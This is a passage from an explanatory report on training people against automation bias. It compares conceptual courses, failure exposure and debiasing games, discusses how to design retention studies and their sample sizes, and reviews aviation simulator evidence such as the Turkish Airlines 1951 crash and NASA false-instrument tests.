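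Telling people about the bias can cover more kinds of error than letting them experience automation failures. An instructor can describe both omission and commission errors in a minute, whereas the AutoCAMS students who experienced missed alarms became more watchful between alarms but no more careful about diagnoses. However, Skitka's crews learned about both kinds of error, and their course reduced only commission errors.

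People also need a reason to apply a rule when doing so takes effort and the aid is usually right. *Check the box!* recounts that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. This responsibility gave participants more reason to check. Seeing the aid fail also gives people a reason to check, but a course on the bias may not.

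Some evidence suggests that people's expectations of an AI can affect how much they rely on it even when information about its flaws does not. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study in which Vered and colleagues told people about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error. The participants still followed its incorrect recommendations, but those who began with a negative impression of the AI were more reluctant to accept its advice. Similarly, in the AutoCAMS experiments, students who were warned and also experienced a failure checked more than students who were only warned, but this does not show whether experience would work better than a good course.

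No published experiment appears to have compared automation bias in people randomly assigned to either a conceptual course or failure exposure, with equal training time. Skitka's crews all learned by briefing, and none of the Berlin groups took a course on the bias. Researchers studying other errors of judgment have compared a training video with a training game, but they did not measure reliance on automation.

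The effects of failure exposure and a short course are hard to compare across studies because almost everything else differed too. Skitka's short course reduced commission errors by about a third, while one early false diagnosis in the Berlin series reduced them by more than three-quarters. But the Berlin students had practised for hours, and Skitka's for five minutes. The two kinds of training also started from very different error rates. Crews given the weakest briefing in Skitka's study followed 64% of wrong directives, while only 20% of the Berlin students without the early failure followed a false diagnosis.

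The errors were not comparable either. The Berlin figures come from a single false diagnosis at the end of the session, whereas Skitka averaged over six wrong directives. A crew that noticed the first directive was wrong may have been more suspicious of the next five. If so, the crews with the weakest briefing were also exposed to some failures during the test, which would make the course look less effective than it was.

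The effect of a warning can vary widely even on the same task. Vicente and Matute used the same warning, pictures and simulated AI in their second and third experiments. While the AI was advising, the warned group made about 40% fewer errors than the unwarned group in one experiment and less than 10% fewer in the other.

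## Studies that test people again weeks or months later

Almost all the experiments described so far tested people on the day of their training. The process-control experiment with 45 people tested them a week later, but it had no same-day test for comparison. Psychologists who study other errors of judgment have tested people up to three months after training. Their results apply to automation bias only by inference, and the strength of that inference depends on how good their tests were.

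### What a retention test needs

To measure retention, researchers have to test an untrained group at the same delay as the trained group. Operators keep learning at work after a course ends, where some will notice the software make a real error, and people also learn from being tested. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some participants watched a video that taught nothing about bias. These participants were less biased some weeks later than just after the video, apparently because they had practised on the earlier questions. Without this group, the experimenters would have credited the training with an improvement that came from the tests.

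The researcher also needs to test different people on each date, because experiencing a single automation failure in the first test can train the control group. Most of the automation's advice should be correct on every date, so that people who distrust all of it don't appear skilled at spotting its errors.

With these groups in place, the researcher can calculate how much of the effect remains:

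benefit = error rate of the untrained group − error rate of the trained group on the same date

retained share = benefit at follow-up ÷ benefit just after training

Here is an invented example, in which each operator receives one wrong recommendation among many correct ones:

| Date of test | Untrained operators who follow it | Trained operators who follow it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
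| Three months later | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |

The retained share is 7.5 ÷ 15, or one half. If the untrained operators had also improved to 12.5% by the later date, because several of them had experienced a real failure at work, the retained share would be zero. The trained operators' result would be the same, but they would no longer be doing better than colleagues who never took the training.

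The retained share can be misleading when the benefit just after training is small. If the groups differ by two points at first and by three points later, the retained share is 1.5, although both differences could easily be due to chance. Anyone who reports a retained share should therefore also report the two benefits.

### How many people it takes

Commission errors are uncommon enough that such a study has to be large. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they expect. The second figure is the power of the study. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

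n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the example, the researcher needs about 76 people per group to detect the benefit just after training, when the error rates are 20% and 5%. By the follow-up, half the benefit has gone, and she needs about 379 per group to detect the difference between 20% and 12.5%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number. It rises a little further here because an error rate of 12.5% varies more from sample to sample than one of 5%.

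Even with 379 people per group, a study could show only that some benefit remained. Showing that the benefit had shrunk from 15 points to 7.5 would require comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. By the same conventions, that takes about 670 people in each of four groups, or nearly 2,700 in all. The Berlin groups had at most 22 people each. A study with groups of that size would have at best about a one in three chance of detecting even the full difference between 20% and 5%. If a small study finds no benefit after three months, that is therefore very weak evidence that the training has worn off.

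In the follow-ups described below, between a fifth and a quarter of participants typically did not return. A researcher who expects to lose a fifth has to start with 474 people per group to finish with 379. Those who return may also be the ones who took the training most seriously.

She could instead measure how much people check, as the Berlin researchers did with their verification scores. About 64 people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in such a score, and about 250 per group are enough to detect a quarter. Those numbers make a follow-up practical. But some of the Berlin students opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so a study that measures only checking could suggest the training had lasted even if errors had returned to their old level.

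### Twelve studies of other biases

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies that trained people against a bias and then tested them either at least 14 days later or in a realistic setting unlike the training. From 52 articles they kept 12, which contained 17 experiments. All 12 measured retention, after delays of up to about three months, and one also measured transfer by the reviewers' strict definition. The reviewers concluded that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life and asked for follow-ups of at least a year.

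None of the 12 studies measured automation bias. The review lists 14 biases, such as overconfidence and the sunk-cost fallacy, and most of the experiments concern six of them. The review may have missed delayed tests of automation bias, because Korteling and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "debiasing" and some researchers use other terms. The Berlin researchers, for example, wrote of misuse and complacency.

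The evidence is also narrow, given the number of studies. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, and several came from one programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. The agency wanted to train its analysts out of particular biases, so it paid research teams to build games and produced a training video for comparison. The teams were therefore testing their own games against the agency's video, although Morewedge, who led one of the teams, reports that independent analysts confirmed his team's results.

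These comparisons are still the closest available test of practice against conceptual teaching. Viewers learn what the biases are and how to avoid them, much as operators would in a conceptual course. Players make biased decisions and then find out that they did, which resembles failure exposure followed by feedback.

### A game against a video

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people recruited in Pittsburgh to watch a video of about 30 minutes or play a game of about 60 minutes. The video defined three biases, showed them acted out and suggested remedies. In the game, players looked for a missing neighbour and had to make judgments from limited evidence in situations that encouraged the same three biases. After each level, experts explained the biases, and players saw how biased their own judgments had been and did practice problems with immediate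 feedback.

The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances) and bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). Everyone took a test before training, another straight after it, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

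| Biases and training | People at follow-up | Reduction in bias just after training | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three, game | 130 | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First three, video | 66 | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Other three, game | 126 | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Other three, video | 66 | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The game did better than the video in both experiments right after training. Its advantage was still clear after 8 weeks in one experiment, but in the other, which tested three different biases, it had shrunk to borderline statistical significance after 12 weeks. Because the experiments differed in both the delay and the biases tested, they cannot show whether the advantage of practice wears off or was smaller for those three biases from the start.

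People who watched a half-hour explanatory video, without any practice, were also less biased two or three months later than they had been before it. This counts against the view that conceptual teaching inevitably fades within weeks. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the video, because neither experiment had an untrained group. The reduction in bias at follow-up was about 75% of the reduction just after training for both games and the second video, and slightly more than 100% for the first video. These percentages don't show how much of the training effect lasted, because they include whatever people learned by taking the test three times, and about a fifth of the participants did not return for the last one.

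Confirmation bias is probably the closest of the six biases to automation bias. An operator who verifies a diagnosis has to look for the reading that would refute it, and several AutoCAMS students who followed a wrong diagnosis reported seeing the value that would have confirmed it. The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations just after training and by about half as much, 0.58, after 8 weeks. The video reduced it by 0.38 and then 0.26.

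Morewedge and colleagues also tested forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, and players improved on these too. They did slightly better on the taught forms just after training, but after 8 weeks the difference was not significant. This transfer is modest, from some written problems to others of a different type, but it suggests that players had learned more than the answers to particular puzzles.

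The game took about twice as long as the video, so its advantage could reflect more training. *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game* (Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) can partly rule this out, because some participants played for 30 minutes, as long as the comparison group's video, while others played for 60. In its game, MACBETH, the player is an intelligence analyst who must identify the suspect, place and method of a planned terrorist attack. The game penalizes settling on a theory too early and rewards looking for evidence against it.

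In the first of two experiments, 411 of 508 students completed a follow-up after 8 weeks. Playing a 30-minute game once reduced confirmation bias more than watching a video of the same length, and the longer game did no better than the shorter one. On a scale where higher scores mean less bias, the whole sample averaged 10.2 before training. Eight weeks afterwards, students who had played once averaged 12.4 and those who had watched the video averaged 9.8, so the video apparently did not reduce confirmation bias. In the second experiment, with 436 students at follow-up, the game again reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, with no decline over the 8 weeks.

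The game had no such advantage on the fundamental attribution error. In the second experiment, players and viewers relied equally on character to explain people's behaviour. In the first, every group relied less on character after training, as intended. But 8 weeks later, every group also gave less weight to circumstances, which the training was meant to make them consider more. Perhaps they had become less willing to accept explanations of any kind. Similarly, an operator who learned to distrust both the software and the gauges would pass a test that measured only her distrust of the software.

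Korteling and colleagues' summary of results from other games is similarly uneven. Shaw and colleagues tested 234 participants and found that after 8 weeks a game outperformed the video only on confirmation bias. Veinott and colleagues tested 157 participants and found an advantage for the game on all three biases they measured. Rhodes and colleagues compared several games with a video, using a combined score for five biases. Four of the five games outperformed the video after 8 weeks in one experiment, but none of the three best games did so after 12 weeks in another.

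At 8 weeks, practice fairly consistently reduced confirmation bias more than explanation did. Its advantage was much less consistent for other biases or at 12 weeks. If automation bias behaves like confirmation bias, the effects of practice on failures should outlast those of a lecture. But the other biases did not all respond alike, and there is no direct evidence of which bias automation bias would resemble.

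### A second session

In *Effective Mitigation of Anchoring Bias, Projection Bias, and Representativeness Bias*, Clegg, McKernan and colleagues tested 191 people who watched a video, played a game once, or played it twice, 10 or 12 days apart. According to Korteling and colleagues, those who played twice did no better than those who played once when tested straight after training, but they did better after 12 weeks. By then, the game still reduced projection bias and the video did not, while both still reduced representativeness bias.

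An earlier experiment by Clegg's group, with 390 participants, had a similar result for confirmation bias. A second session made no difference immediately after training but helped after 8 weeks. Testing people only on the last day of either programme would have missed the second session's benefit.

Repetition does not always help, though. In Dunbar and colleagues' first experiment, playing twice reduced confirmation bias more than playing once, both just after training and 8 weeks later, but it made no difference to the fundamental attribution error. Veinott and colleagues found no benefit from repetition for any bias.

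Bessarabova and colleagues (2016, *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*) also used MACBETH, in three experiments on bias blind spot. In the first, students who played twice had improved more just after training than those who played once. In the second, students who played once had improved more just after training, and those who played twice caught up only by the 8-week test, because they had kept improving. (Korteling and colleagues mistakenly report that playing twice produced the larger immediate improvement in this second experiment.) Neither experiment shows a clear lasting benefit of the second session.

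These papers are also less independent than they look. Bessarabova's second experiment varied the timing of feedback in the same game as Dunbar's first, and her third compared solo and group play, as Dunbar's second did. Both teams recruited students at two universities and tested them again after 8 weeks. The two teams may well have measured different biases in largely the same people.

In all these experiments, the second session came within two weeks of the first, so the two sessions were more like one course split over two dates than initial training followed by a refresher, which would come months later, after part of the effect had worn off. The results give some reason to split a day of simulator practice in two, but employers cannot use them to work out when operators will need retraining.

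### Remembering the lesson and applying it

Bessarabova and colleagues measured knowledge and bias separately, and the two changed differently over 8 weeks. To test knowledge, they gave students three short stories and asked which bias each one illustrated. To measure bias blind spot, they asked students to rate how strongly they and the average student showed various biases, then took the difference between the two ratings.

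| Measure | Before training | Just after | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 3), first experiment | 1.04 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| Knowledge (out of 3), second experiment | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Bias blind spot, first experiment | 2.76 | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Bias blind spot, second experiment | 2.64 | 1.81 | 1.67 |

The students forgot most of what they had learned about the bias but still rated themselves as less exceptional. Morewedge and colleagues also found that, just after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases than people who had played the game, but were more biased themselves. Two or three months later, the two groups knew about the same amount, but in the first experiment the players were still less biased.

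A quiz on automation bias six months after a course could mislead an employer, because operators may forget the term "commission error" but still compare reports with readings, or remember what it means but no longer make the comparison.

Bias blind spot is a weak stand-in for biased behaviour. A student who remembers only that everyone underestimates their own bias can rate herself as more biased without judging anything differently. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, measured both bias blind spot and confirmation bias before and after a training session. They found that people whose blind spot shrank most were no more likely than others to become less prone to confirmation bias. A course could similarly persuade operators that they are susceptible to automation bias without getting them to check the automation's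 output.

The experiments also tested whether explanation adds anything to practice. In Bessarabova's first experiment, half the students only lost points when they made biased decisions, while the other half also received definitions and quizzes. The explanations improved knowledge just after training but made no clear difference to bias blind spot at any test. Explanation seems to have mattered more for the other biases that MACBETH addressed. Dunbar, Miller and colleagues found in *Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2014) that the game worked better than the video when the game included explicit teaching and people played it repeatedly. Korteling and colleagues regard that study as inconclusive, partly because the results depended on where the students took part.

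Lee and colleagues, also in the review, tested the combination by giving 301 people a slideshow lecture, a game or both. After four weeks, the benefits of the lecture alone and the game alone had shrunk significantly, while people who had received both kept theirs. They presumably also spent more time in training. Still, this is a reason for an employer who can afford both a conceptual course and simulator practice to consider combining them.

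Aczel and colleagues came closest to testing a conceptual course on its own. Some of their 154 participants learned the definitions of several biases and ways to avoid them, and others practised recognising the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, only the recognition practice had a measurable effect, and only on a combined score for four errors in statistical reasoning.

### How far the games are from a control room

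The game-and-video experiments mostly compare teaching with teaching plus practice and feedback, because the games also contained lessons. This comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to add simulator sessions to an existing course, but it does not show how well practice would work without the lessons.

The tests are a bigger obstacle. In a typical question on confirmation bias, a person reads about a theory and chooses which of several questions would best test it, so she already knows there is something to check. An operator has to break off from other work, without a prompt, to look at a panel that has matched the software several hundred times. Someone could answer every question correctly and still never look at the panel. A questionnaire also cannot measure omission errors, because answering a question does not show whether someone would notice that an alarm had failed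 to sound.

Conditions between training and follow-up also differ. People who learned about confirmation bias went back to ordinary life, where they would have had little reason to conclude that looking for contrary evidence is pointless. Operators go back to software that is nearly always right, and using it daily may either weaken the habit of checking or maintain it. Either way, the 8-week results from the games are a poor basis for deciding when to schedule a refresher.

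The participants all knew what the follow-up was about, because the link to the new test came from the researchers who had trained them. Receiving it reminded them of the training, and sceptics of such training argue that people correct for a bias only when something prompts them.

### A decision that nobody announced as a test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* by testing people without telling them. Students at a business school in Paris could sign up for a free session with the missing-neighbour game, which the school described as a way to improve managerial decisions. They also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses, taught by different staff. Some happened to play the game before the case, and others had signed up for a later date. Nobody told them the game and the case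 were connected.

In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw on a cold day. The story and the prize money favour racing. One graph plots past engine failures against temperature and seems inconclusive. Another graph, drawn to a different scale, plots the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

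Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The trained students' rate was 13.4 percentage points lower, or 19% lower in relative terms. One printing of the paper gives 29%, which does not match its figures. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer, and dismissed it as too few to matter. The effect is modest, since most trained students still made the wrong choice, but it is evidence that an hour and a half of practice can influence a different kind of decision when nobody mentions the training.

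The evidence on how long this lasted is weaker. Most of the trained students had played the game no more than 11 days before the case, and 56.8% of them chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played it 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and concluded that the effect had not weakened. However, the students who had waited longer did not differ significantly from the untrained students either (p is about 0.23 on the published figures). Relative to the untrained group, the benefit was 15.4 points at the short delay and 9.0 at the long one, which suggests that about 58% of it remained. With only 57 people at the longer delay, the true share could plausibly be anything from none to all.

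The students also chose their own sessions, so keener or more careful students might have signed up for the early ones. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for grades. The effect was also at least as large among students who played within about a day before or after the case, where self-selection should matter least. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though these checks cannot replace random assignment.

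A more important weakness for automation bias is that withdrawing from the race was always the right answer, so a student whom the game had made generally more cautious would have scored as less biased. The trained students were indeed less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not account for the effect, but they did not test a version of the case in which the data favoured racing. In an equivalent control-room test, every recommendation would be wrong, and an operator who trusted none of them would get a perfect score.

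The students' written reasons raise the same doubt. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. But they did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they made no more use of temperature, the fact that should have decided the matter. The training seems to have made them less eager to argue for the favoured option but no better at finding what was wrong with it, which is the skill an operator needs to work out which pump is failing.

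Korteling and colleagues object that the students may have learned only a "trick", such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, while their general tendency to favour their own beliefs stayed the same. Such a trick might still be enough for supervising automation. An operator who habitually looks for the reading that would prove a report wrong does not need to reason better about everything else, provided that she still does so months later and takes in what it shows.

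None of these people were professionals at work either. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave a 40-minute session to 71 analysts who assess national risks for a European government, and to 118 master's students. The session combined a scripted talk with a group exercise on the same motor-racing case. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students at first and improved by about as much, so expertise did not make the training useless. But the experiment can't measure retention, because it had no untrained group and gave the second test right after the training.

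## Simulator training and its results in aviation

Airline pilots supervise automation that is nearly always right, and they train in simulators throughout their careers for the times when it isn't. If scenario-based training has a lasting effect on professionals, aviation is a likely place to find it. But aviation researchers have mostly measured how well pilots fly or how they handle surprises, and have much less often measured whether pilots notice a false output from the automation.

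### A false height on the approach to Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board, was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul. Its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, displayed −8 feet while the aircraft was still in the air. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. Meanwhile, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its descent path. The aircraft slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It crashed 1.5 kilometres north of the runway, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2009). The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

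The investigators blamed other factors as well as the altimeter. Air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. An aircraft in that position needs little power to descend, so idling engines may not have looked wrong at first. The crew also departed from standard procedures, chiefly by neglecting or dismissing signs that they should abandon the landing.

Because of those signs, the accident can count as automation bias even under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, which requires that contradicting evidence was available. The pilots only had to see that the speed was falling with the engines at idle and take over from the autothrottle; they did not have to work out which instrument had failed. If they were relying on the autothrottle to control the speed, they made an omission error.

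The pilots in the accident needed three skills that researchers often combine in one measure of performance: detecting that the automation was doing the wrong thing, thinking clearly when the stall warning came on, and recovering the aircraft by hand. A pilot may be excellent at recovering from a stall and still not check the airspeed in time to prevent one.

### How instructors build a session

To prepare crews for this hazard, an instructor could program the simulator to feed a false height to one altimeter during an approach. The briefing would describe an ordinary flight. She would vary the timing of the failure between crews and run some approaches without one, so that pilots could not just wait for the failure.

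She would also keep the crew busy, because people tend to stop checking automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The Flight Safety Foundation describes two such scenarios from a study of startle training. In one, a crew bound for Newark has to hold because of bad weather and leaves the holding pattern with about 55 minutes of fuel. A landing gear warning then forces a go-around. In the other, a crew is steering around storms at high altitude when ice blocks the airspeed sensors. The automatic flight system disengages, and a stall indication briefly appears.

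The instructor then has to judge more than whether the aircraft landed safely. *Calspan Loss-of-Control Studies Using In-flight Simulation* (Knotts, 2012) describes a rating scheme from a programme that taught US Navy pilots to recover from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far outside its normal range. Instructors gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for recognising the event, the pilot's surprise, the time taken to make sense of the event, and the recovery. In a study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), researchers scored forty KLM pilots with a list of observable behaviours. They fitted the classroom and simulator work into the time and facilities of a normal recurrent training session, so an airline would not need extra simulator days.

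In the debrief on a false altimeter reading, the instructor would ask which pilot looked at the other altimeter, what it showed and whether that pilot told their colleague. Without these questions, a crew that went around for another reason might leave thinking it had caught the fault.

Regulators shape much of this training through the checks that pilots must pass. Under European Union rules, an airline pilot normally has to pass a proficiency check every six months. The scenarios are standardised so that examiners can treat pilots alike, which makes the checks fairly predictable. Airlines can organise training sessions the same way, so pilots know roughly what to expect.

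Evidence-based training is a response to this problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual on it in 2013. Airlines that adopt it choose scenarios from data on accidents and everyday flights, and assess general abilities such as workload management instead of repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres. This evidence shows which situations pilots need to practise, but not how long they stay good at handling them afterwards.

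Regulators also issue guidance on particular hazards. For example, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises airlines on how to train and check pilots' responses to approaching and full stalls. Better stall recovery might have given the crew of flight 1951 a last chance, but it would not have helped them notice the autothrottle's error.

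### The same failures, announced and unannounced

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether pilots could use their training when they did not expect to need it. Eighteen airline pilots each faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off, both in the form familiar from training and in less predictable circumstances. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press summary of the experiment, reports that all eighteen responded correctly to the familiar versions. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that the pilots took longer to respond and followed the procedures less well when the events came unexpectedly.

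These pilots remembered what to do, since they did it in the familiar versions, but they had trouble recognising when to do it. The experiment did not vary the time since their last training, so it measures transfer to a less predictable setting, not retention. All three events were real emergencies in the aircraft or the air around it, and none required the pilots to reject a false output.

Gawron and Jones (2002) found a similar pattern in an earlier study of forty airline pilots, split into five groups of eight with different backgrounds in upset training. All forty recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, which airlines routinely train for. But few knew how to bank the aircraft to lower a nose that had risen too high, and very few thought of using unequal engine power to stop a roll caused by a faulty rudder or aileron. They also recovered poorly from stalls caused by ice. Gawron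 and Jones take the wind shear result as proof that training works. This is reasonable for wind shear, but because all forty pilots recovered, the result cannot show which kind of training was responsible.

An experiment published in 2018 tested whether less predictable training would carry over better to a new situation. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, which behaved differently from the jets they flew at work. Each completed fourteen short practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, totalling about half an hour of flying. Ten pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and practised near-identical versions in a row. The other ten were told only that something would go wrong, and the experimenters mixed their failures and varied the timing, the wind and the affected side of the aircraft.

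The main test combined these failures in a new way. During take-off from an unfamiliar airport, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling uneven engine power but had never landed in this condition. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with such small groups (p is about 0.005 by Fisher's exact test).

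Varied practice did not clearly help the pilots recognise the failures sooner. They named the engine failure after 22 seconds on average, compared with 20.5 seconds for the pilots with predictable practice. But by the time the aircraft had slowed to a critical speed of 80 knots, the pilots with varied practice had reduced the throttle on the good engine to an average of 19% of its maximum, compared with 56% in the other group. At that speed, high power on one side can roll the aircraft beyond the pilot's control. The pilots with varied practice seem to have understood this better, and they also rated the events as easier to understand.

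The same experiment contained a test much closer to automation bias, although the experimenters included it only to check that the groups were otherwise alike. Between the practice and the main test, all the pilots took off with a faulty airspeed indicator. From liftoff, the indicated speed dropped another knot below the true speed every second. The pilots could discover the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, climb rate or ground speed.

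Pilots with varied practice correctly named the faulty indicator after an average of 118 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the others. If the error kept growing at the same rate, the reading was well over 100 knots too low by then. The 18-second difference was not statistically significant, though groups of nine or ten pilots are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, varied practice with engines and rudders greatly improved pilots' landings with a damaged aircraft but did not clearly improve their ability to spot a false reading. This fits the narrow learning in the AutoCAMS experiments, where students became more careful about whichever function had failed in training.

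The pilots took both tests soon after practising. The experimenters themselves point out that their results give no insight into long-term effects.

### Training for startle and surprise

Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected. Startle is a faster bodily and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate their effects. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short simulated flights. Some were normal, and others included a lightning strike, a blank display, a false stall warning or cargo that broke loose with a loud noise. Throughout each event, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even.

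Pilots who rated themselves as more startled took longer to respond to the numbers. Chen and colleagues found no such association for surprise. Pilots gave these ratings after each flight, so those who had struggled with the numbers might have remembered being more startled. If startle did cause the delay, however, it could leave pilots less able to check anything when they most need to.

A startled pilot may also reject automation that is working properly. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025) describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, in which the crew pulled back on the controls during a stall and overrode the automatic safety system. Training that only made pilots more suspicious of automation would not have helped them.

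Several airlines and researchers have developed short routines for recovering from startle before acting. Pilots who are taught such a routine may not use it, even on the same day. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, showed 38 airline pilots a video lesson during their recurrent training and then gave them a scenario in which they could apply the method. Only seven (18.4%) did. Many considered it hard to apply, both in that scenario and in real flights. The lesson was similar in form to a short conceptual course, and the pilots had not had time to forget it before the scenario.

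Pilots may get more use out of a method that their airline has adopted. In *First Look*, the first evaluation of such a method in operational practice, published in the aviation safety magazine HindSight, Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues report that pilots used and appreciated the method and felt that it helped them. Pilots found it hardest to apply when they needed it most, for example when a cockpit window cracked in flight, so Blundell and colleagues recommend practising it in difficult situations. The evidence is mainly pilots' own accounts, which show that a method can stay in use on regular flights but not how much it improves decisions.

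None of this addresses the early part of an accident like flight 1951. The autothrottle reduced power roughly as it does on every landing. A pilot who has learned to breathe and take stock after a shock still needs something to prompt her to check the airspeed before the shock.

### False instruments with the warnings switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, came closer to testing whether pilots verify. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew in a full simulator at NASA. The researchers secretly disabled the system that normally alerts the crew to failed instruments, then introduced three faults. Two faults affected only the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator, leaving correct instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. The third made every airspeed reading wrong.

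| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. With the altimeter and heading indicator, about a third then did not compare the suspect reading with a working instrument. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter strayed from their assigned altitude. The totals imply that seven of the eleven who did cross-check it also strayed, perhaps because they looked too late. As with the AutoCAMS students, looking at the right reading did not always prevent errors.

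The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed. Pilots could tell that something was wrong by comparing instruments, but they then had to rely on what they knew about pitch and engine power. Half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it thirteen times.

These tests measure verification but only partly measure automation bias. In the altimeter test, the flight director, an automated display that shows the pilot where to steer, was correct, but three-quarters of the pilots disregarded it and followed the faulty altimeter. They trusted a plain instrument over the automation. Training therefore needs to teach pilots to compare sources, because a rule that instruments outrank automation would have led them to the same mistake.

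Seven of the sixteen pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did not do detectably better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. The result is weak evidence against the training, because the sample was small and the pilots themselves reported how often they practised. It agrees with the 2001 study in which professional pilots' automation bias persisted despite explicit training to verify.

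Participants in the simulator also had less help than they would in a real cockpit, because the second pilot beside each of them had been told not to point out anything unusual. On a real flight, a colleague might have noticed the other altimeter, although the same 2001 study gives little reason to count on that.

### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues also tested how well the sixteen pilots flew without their usual automation. Their basic handling was largely intact, even though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their navigation was much worse. When following a route using older radio beacons, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Most could still tune the equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

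The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. While the flight computer handled the route, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it has taken over. Routine supervision would then serve as practice only for pilots who keep following the automation. However, the correlations could also arise if less skilled pilots find it harder to concentrate.

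The study could not measure how much the pilots had forgotten, despite its title, because nobody had tested them when their skills were fresh. A pilot who failed to cross-check in the simulator may never have cross-checked reliably.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying and tested them again four months later. The pilots had retained their skills in scanning the instruments and moving the controls well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues see this difference reflected in the US rules on recent experience. Pilots without passengers may go almost two years without flying if they stay in conditions where they can navigate by sight, but only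 six months if they fly by instruments.

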